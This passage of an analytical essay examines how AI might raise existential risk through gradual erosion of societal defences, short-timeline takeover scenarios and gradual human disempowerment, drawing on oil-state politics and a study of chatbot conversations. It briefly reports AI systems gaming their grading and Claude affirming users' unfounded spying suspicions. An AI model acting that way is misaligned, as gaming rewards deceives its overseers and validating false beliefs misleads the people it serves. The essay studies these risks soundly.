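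Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), considers an unrecoverable collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. He thinks the political and ethical systems that would dominate the rebuilt world matter more. People might recover all their technology and still end up under a worse kind of government than the one that collapsed.

### Erosion as a risk factor

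AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if the sixth premise doesn't hold for the collapse it causes. AI would then be a risk factor, a term Ord defines to include anything that leaves us less able to respond to an existential catastrophe. His standard example is a war between great powers. The war itself might be survivable, but it could lead the countries involved to develop and use worse weapons.

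A 1977 accident on Tenerife, the deadliest in aviation history, illustrates the idea on a much smaller scale. Two airliners collided on a runway. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, explain that a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife. The airport became too crowded for planes to use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff, and separate routes would have prevented the collision. The attack contributed to the crash indirectly, by disabling a protection against it.

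Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply this idea to AI systems that already existed when they wrote. They draw a diagram with arrows leading from AI, through its effects on information, cybersecurity and the balance of power, to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and uncontrolled advanced AI. For example, social media algorithms might polarise voters, whose representatives then refuse to compromise on laws that would reduce these dangers.

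The arrows stand for argued effects, most of which nobody has measured. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose to leave out most of AI's benefits, and say they are not estimating its overall effect. So their map can't show whether AI makes the world more dangerous on balance. For example, AI might spread a false rumour about a vaccine that it may also have helped to design.

The risk-factor reading is still easier to defend than the full accumulative hypothesis, because it does not require AI's harms to push society over a threshold or cause a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her view, in which the harms add up to a catastrophe that need not be existential.

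### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers that protect humanity from extinction. *Prevention* keeps catastrophes from happening. *Response* keeps a catastrophe from becoming global. *Resilience*, which they use in a narrower sense than ecologists do, is humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe and recover from it. A danger has to get past all three, so the probability that it causes extinction is

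p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. The formula works for existential catastrophe if e also includes the chance of a permanent collapse.

Suppose, with invented figures, that prevention fails 1% of the time, response 10% and resilience 5%. The table shows what happens if erosion makes some of these failures half as likely again:

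| | Prevention fails | Response fails | Resilience fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erosion | 1% | 10% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Erosion weakens response only | 1% | 15% | 5% | 0.0075% |
| Erosion weakens all three | 1.5% | 15% | 7.5% | 0.017% |

In the last row, the overall risk has more than tripled, although no single layer looks much worse. Widespread but moderate harm could matter a great deal in this way. Distrust of experts, for example, might weaken all three layers at once, because people would ignore warnings, resist emergency measures and cooperate less in rebuilding.

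Most of the added danger is of a catastrophe that humanity recovers from. The chance of a global catastrophe, c × g, rises from 0.1% to 0.225%, an increase of 0.125 percentage points. The chance of an existential catastrophe rises by only 0.012 points. Someone who is sure that humanity would always recover should still worry about the 0.125-point increase.

Multiplying average failure rates can also understate the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, compare safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese and point out that our chances depend on whether the holes in different slices are independent. Suppose society is equally likely to be healthy, with failure rates of 0.5%, 5% and 2.5%, or eroded, with rates of 1.5%, 15% and 7.5%. The average rates are still 1%, 10% and 5%, but the average risk is 0.00875%, 75% higher than the 0.005% we get by multiplying the averages.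 Nearly all of that risk comes from the eroded society, where every layer is weak at the same time.

AI could reduce the risk in the same way. If it made prevention fail 50% more often but response fail half as often, the overall risk would fall by a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model how a change in one layer affects another, and nobody has good estimates of how AI affects any of the layers.

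### A weaker response to a pandemic

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that controlling a pandemic requires a public willing to quarantine, wear masks and get vaccinated, and that AI could undermine this by spreading false claims. The path from there to an existential catastrophe has four links:

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI makes people less willing to believe health officials | Chatbots can change beliefs in experiments, for better or worse, but there is no good evidence of a wider loss of trust in health officials because of AI |
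| Distrustful people ignore health advice, so more become infected | Correlations between trust and Covid-19 outcomes, most of them in the expected direction |
| The outbreak becomes a global catastrophe | Strong evidence that pandemics can do this, but the effect of a poor response varies with the disease |
| The survivors never recover | None, and recovery from the Black Death points the other way |

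A small loss of trust could matter because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every five days and a government needs ten extra days to persuade people to stay at home, it will face four times as many infections when they do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend preparing plans that people can carry out quickly. They also warn against plans that the disaster would disable, such as instructions for a power cut that exist only on a computer.

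This last step in the argument is the weakest. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. An engineered disease might be worse. Ord put the chance that one causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 30, though critics think that is too high.

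Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention that AI might help someone engineer such a disease, which would weaken prevention. If AI also caused the distrust that weakens the response, the two effects would multiply.

### A weaker response to a nuclear crisis

Suppose two nuclear powers are already competing over AI, and their troops clash at a border. A convincing fake recording appears in which one side's president orders a nuclear strike. The other side's officers have a few minutes to decide whether it is real, and they have come to rely on an AI system for that judgment.

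The first step in this story is that competition over AI made the two countries more hostile. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that an AI arms race could increase hostility, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks might make a first strike more tempting by giving one side better access to the other's secrets. These arguments are reasonable, but no measurements support them. Ord attributes the recent rise in nuclear risk to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race, so AI would be at most one of several causes.

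The next link in the argument is that officers who depend on AI are worse at recognising a false alarm. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to treat a missile warning as false is evidence that one person's judgement can matter enormously. It does not show that AI would have made his judgement worse, and a good system might have recognised the false alarm sooner than he did. Armed forces could test whether AI has this effect by giving officers false warnings in exercises, with and without AI.

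A nuclear crisis gives people far fewer chances to correct a mistake than a pandemic does. Millions of people affect how a disease spreads, and a government can change its policy the following week, whereas a few people can start a nuclear war in minutes. Public distrust may therefore matter less in a nuclear crisis than a loss of skill among a few dozen officers and advisers.

The evidence that a nuclear war would be a global catastrophe is much better. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that soot from burning cities would block enough sunlight to cause famine, killing more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Other scientists expect much less soot and a milder effect. But even under the higher estimate, around 3 billion people would survive.

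ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. For instance, survivors might be unable to organise the deflection of an asteroid. Yet extinction remains "a very high bar", even for several of these threats together. On both paths, the evidence doesn't cover the final step that would make the catastrophe existential.

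### Serious but probably not existential

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly consider AI's slow social harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners had redesigned buildings and working practices around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's harms, such as inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies.

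People can make a system safer after a failure they did not foresee. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators then made the next crash less dangerous by adding new limits that pause trading when prices move too fast.

This is a good reason to expect most harm from AI to be recoverable, but it doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, the one in the middle of the range they think possible, and have not tried to estimate probabilities. The median outcome could involve no catastrophe whether the chance of one is 1% or 20%.

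Their main remedy for catastrophic risks is to make society more resilient, and the risk-factor reading leads to the same remedy. So people who disagree about the sixth premise could still agree on hiring more public health staff or keeping hospitals able to work without AI.

### If powerful AI arrives within a few years

An accumulative catastrophe would take time to build up, and some forecasters think little time is left. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the forecasters who worked on it think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless a substantial, deliberate slowdown prevents it. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

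Christiano wrote one of the best-known stories of slow decline in 2019. He has since told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). He worries that developers reward AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading.

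If these forecasts are right, an AI takeover may happen before slow erosion can cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh sets her "perfect storm" scenario in 2040. If the chance of a takeover were 10% a year, the chance of getting through the fourteen years until then without one would be 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%.

The sixth premise would also matter less, because a takeover could itself prevent recovery. Survivors of an ordinary collapse can try to rebuild for thousands of years, and one success may be enough, but after a takeover a system more capable than they are could stop every attempt.

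Erosion would then matter mainly because it weakened people's ability to prevent the takeover. Suppose a healthy society has a 20% chance of losing control to AI within a few years, and overworked regulators and a confused public raise that to 22%. The risk grows by only a tenth, whereas it tripled in the three-layer example. But because the starting risk is so much higher, the increase adds two percentage points of existential risk, more than 150 times the 0.012 points added in that example.

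These forecasts could also be right about AI's abilities but wrong about a takeover. AI might then do fifteen years' worth of social damage in three, leaving courts and schools much less time to adapt, though it might also speed up some repairs.

The timing affects what to protect first. A decline in what students learn could leave a country short of doctors and engineers over fifteen years, but it would hardly matter over three years, because today's students would not yet be in those jobs. Over the shorter period, the urgent task would be to make sure the people who already test, regulate and operate powerful AI systems have the skill to notice a dangerous one and the authority to shut it down.

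## Losing human influence without a collapse

People could also lose control of their future even while hospitals stay open and the economy grows. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. If AI replaces people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, much of that protection disappears.

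### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without trying. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, even if its leaders don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this unintended influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

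In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for people's work. Farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying coffee, and customers can afford it mainly because they are paid for their own work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to other tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. If AI could also make that decision, people would have fewer jobs to move to.

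Companies would have strong reasons to use such AI. Training an accountant takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power, and no minimum wage law applies to AI. The move away from human accountants could begin before AI is good enough to replace them. A student who expects AI to do the accounts in five years has little reason to study accounting, and the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to switch.

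People can lose influence without becoming poor. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60. If output grows to 500 and workers receive 100, they are two-thirds richer, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of food and housing tripled in the example, workers could afford less of both than before.

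The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined every community that adopted them tended to die out. This loosely limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems produced and spread most culture, a destructive idea could persist without human followers.

As an early sign, Kulveit and colleagues point to Sydney, a volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. But people did most of the spreading, and companies now usually adjust their chatbots to prevent such behaviour. Sydney is evidence that AI can easily reproduce a pattern of behaviour, but a culture that no longer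 needs people would require much more than that.

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the need for educated workers helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. AI could weaken all of these constraints on governments by generating taxable profits, watching for unrest and operating weapons.

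Suppose a crackdown on protesters disrupts the economy so badly that citizens pay 20% less tax. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from them loses 16% of its income. A government that gets only 10% from them, and the rest from AI companies, loses 2%, so it has much less financial reason to hold back.

### How the losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence spreads between institutions through the same channels people might use to make one institution restrain another, for example by voting for a government that protects jobs. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies already lobby heavily, and a company that profits from replacing workers could spend some of that profit on weakening the rules that protect the remaining workers.

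Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but the government would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes, and they would depend on its payments. Citizens could no longer pressure it by going on strike, and it could threaten to cut them off. An income alone would therefore not preserve their influence, but that isn't a good reason to refuse the payments, since people with neither jobs nor incomes would be weaker still.

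Competition would make it hard to resist this loss of influence. A bank that has employees review every loan its AI approves will be slower and costlier than a bank that doesn't, and it may lose its customers. A country that limits AI could fall behind its rivals. The richest and best-armed countries might then be those where people have the least influence, although nobody wanted that result. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

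Laws can sometimes overcome competitive pressure, however. Many countries banned child labour even though it was cheap, and if a law binds every bank, a careful bank no longer loses out to its competitors. Organised opposition of the kind Jedlička describes could produce such laws. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that governments had a self-interested reason to ban child labour, since they needed healthy, educated adults. History can't settle this, because it has no example of a government that protected its people without needing them.

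*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models a society in which people irreversibly lose influence within decades. The result depends on equations that nobody has checked against real institutions, so this simulation does not settle the question either.

### How this differs from the accumulative hypothesis

Gradual disempowerment does not require a weakened society, a trigger or a collapse. It therefore avoids the biggest weakness of the accumulative hypothesis, which is that people have usually recovered from collapses. To recover from gradual disempowerment, people would have to take power back from institutions that were working well and no longer needed them.

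However, the argument makes a much stronger assumption about technology, which is that AI will be better or cheaper than people at most tasks, including supervising other AI. Today's harms are therefore poor evidence for it, and some are evidence that people are still needed. For example, a law firm whose AI invents court cases has to employ someone to check its briefs. As AI became more reliable, this harm would shrink but the risk of disempowerment would grow. Loss of skill is one of the few present harms that could contribute to both a collapse and disempowerment, because people who can no longer do a job are easier to replace and less able to judge the AI that replaces them.

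### Governments that live on oil

The nearest real example of a government that doesn't need its people's taxes is a *rentier state*, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and concluded that oil tends to make countries less democratic. Ross suggested that a government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less cause to demand a say in how it spends them. He also suggested that it can buy support, or pay for more police and soldiers.

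Many later studies agreed. In his review *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. He also reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

An experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia tested the part of the theory about taxes. Villagers who experienced a tax monitored their officials more closely, while those who experienced a windfall did not. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between countries, but it concerns village officials rather than dictators.

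Haber and Menaldo made the most influential case against the theory in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that lasting differences between countries could explain the pattern. For instance, a long history of weak institutions might lead a country both to depend on oil and to fail to become democratic. Using data going back to 1800 and methods that follow each country over time, they found no evidence that oil blocks democracy.

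Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often. The difference was fivefold when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers.

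They think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and the profits went to the state. Ross was defending his own theory here, but he reports in his review that Wright and colleagues later found the same change. Something else about the period may have been responsible, especially since many oil-rich autocracies are in the Middle East and North Africa and share much of their recent history.

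If Andersen and Ross are right, their explanation fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, because oil helped autocrats only once it paid for their governments. It also suggests a country's politics would depend on who collects the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI companies, or taxed them instead of its citizens, would resemble an oil state after 1980. If the companies kept the profits, the government would still need its citizens' taxes, though the companies might gain power over the government.

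The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is much weaker. Ross's review describes some studies in which oil makes democracies more stable, others in which it has no such effect, and a few in which it harms only democracies that are poor or have weak institutions. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) examined 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014. They found that oil appeared to harm democracy only when they did not account for the institutions that countries had beforehand.

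Guyana is a recent test. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides more than 37% of government revenue. The ruling party delayed an election and then refused for five months to accept that it had lost. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) attributes this to ethnic divisions and winner-take-all politics, both much older than the oil. The delay also began before the country was producing much oil. But Guyana has had oil money for only a few years, and autocrats elsewhere seem to benefit more from a long period of high oil income than from a sudden increase.

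So the oil evidence supports a narrower claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. Money that doesn't come from citizens helps dictators stay in power, but Norway has had both oil wealth and a secure democracy for decades. A country with strong institutions might also be able to live on AI profits and stay democratic.

The comparison may also understate the danger. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its courts and police, and even the Saudi royal family needs soldiers who will obey. Oil revenue replaces people only as taxpayers, while sufficiently capable AI could also replace them as court staff, police and soldiers, which has not happened in any existing country.

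### What is measurable now

If people were starting to hand over their judgement to AI, their conversations with chatbots might show it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

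Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could lead people to believe false things, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In one pattern, Claude told people they were right to suspect that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. In another, people asked what to say to a romantic partner at every step and sent Claude's replies word for word.

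Taking advice or losing a skill does not by itself count as losing influence. Someone who uses satellite navigation instead of the stars still gets where they want to go. But someone who wants to protect a forest loses some influence if they ask AI to write a public comment and submit one that doesn't express their view, even though they could have written their own.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

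These figures describe what could go wrong. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that someone had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% that someone had done something they regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it.

Claude models also rated the conversations, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a person's rating. This is a lenient test, because a program that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation except those people had rated severe. The severe rates are therefore rough estimates.

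Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, particularly from about June 2025, and it also rose within the riskiest subjects. People may have been deferring to Claude more, but they may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

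Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs up more often than average. This is some of the best evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that those who resist put themselves at a disadvantage, because a company that made its chatbot less willing to take over people's decisions might please its users less. But the evidence is about individuals, and a person can let a chatbot make their relationship decisions while keeping as much influence over the government as anyone else.

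Sharma and colleagues suggest that humans could lose influence through work. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the human members just pass on the AI's judgement, the AI's values will shape what the economy produces. Their data don't show this happening, but the low rate they found for software doesn't rule it out. They were looking for decisions that involve a person's values, and accepting a chatbot's code usually doesn't.

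The obvious measure of human influence over the economy is the share of income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. A narrower measure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, covering businesses outside farming, averaged well over 60% in the second half of the twentieth century and had fallen below 58% by 2010. AI cannot have caused that fall, so any further decline would need careful study before anyone blamed AI.

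Healthy wages would not be very reassuring either. In one model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks AI has not yet taken over, but they collapse before AI can do every task. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want researchers to track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision.

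New products are a poor guide to either figure. CBS News remarked in October 2026 that big technology companies seemed to release a new AI assistant almost daily, and gave Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Dots as examples, but these releases do not show how much people delegate to the assistants. Someone who lets an agent choose their news has given up more control than someone who only lets it reorder printer paper.

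### Votes, loyal AI and warnings

Even if nobody needed their work, people would still have votes, property and legal rights. Retired people are an encouraging example. Most no longer work, yet politicians compete for their support because they vote. A majority of voters could tax AI companies and share out the money, whether or not the companies needed their work.

However, retired people live alongside workers who fund their pensions, staff the courts that protect their savings, and expect to retire themselves. If nobody worked, no such group would exist. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that property is enough, citing the English landowners who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. That example supports only the milder version of their argument, because many of those landowners lost influence without becoming poor.

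Votes are the better protection, but they depend on officials who count them honestly and on soldiers who won't help a defeated leader stay in office. The danger would be greatest if AI replaced those people before anyone had found another way to make a government accept an election result. A country could keep people in these jobs and still get most of the benefits of AI, because it wouldn't have to keep people in every job.

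AI could also make ordinary people stronger. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might use AI to challenge an unfair eviction. The landlord could probably pay for a better system, but the tenant may still gain more. Going from no lawyer to a good one matters more than going from a good one to an excellent one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests.

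This would work less well where the two sides compete on speed or scale, as in financial markets, because whoever can pay for more computing power keeps the advantage. The delegate would also have to serve a person's real interests, and the thumbs-up ratings suggest that people do not always reward that.

Even if AI systems really cared about people, noticed the drift and warned them, the warnings might not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its owner wants is not enough. For example, a bank's AI might warn that replacing loan officers everywhere would leave people with less control over the economy. The bank's managers might believe the warning and still replace their loan officers, because their competitors would. Governments have had good warnings about climate change for decades, and emissions are still higher than when they signed the first climate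 treaty.

A warning about gradual disempowerment would be more useful to a legislature than to the managers of one bank, because a legislature can make rules for all banks. AI could help governments predict the effects of those rules, negotiate them with other countries and check that everyone complies. Kulveit and colleagues include better forecasting and bargaining among their proposals. Trustworthy AI would therefore make gradual disempowerment less likely, though not impossible, provided the warning came while voters could still replace a government that ignored it.
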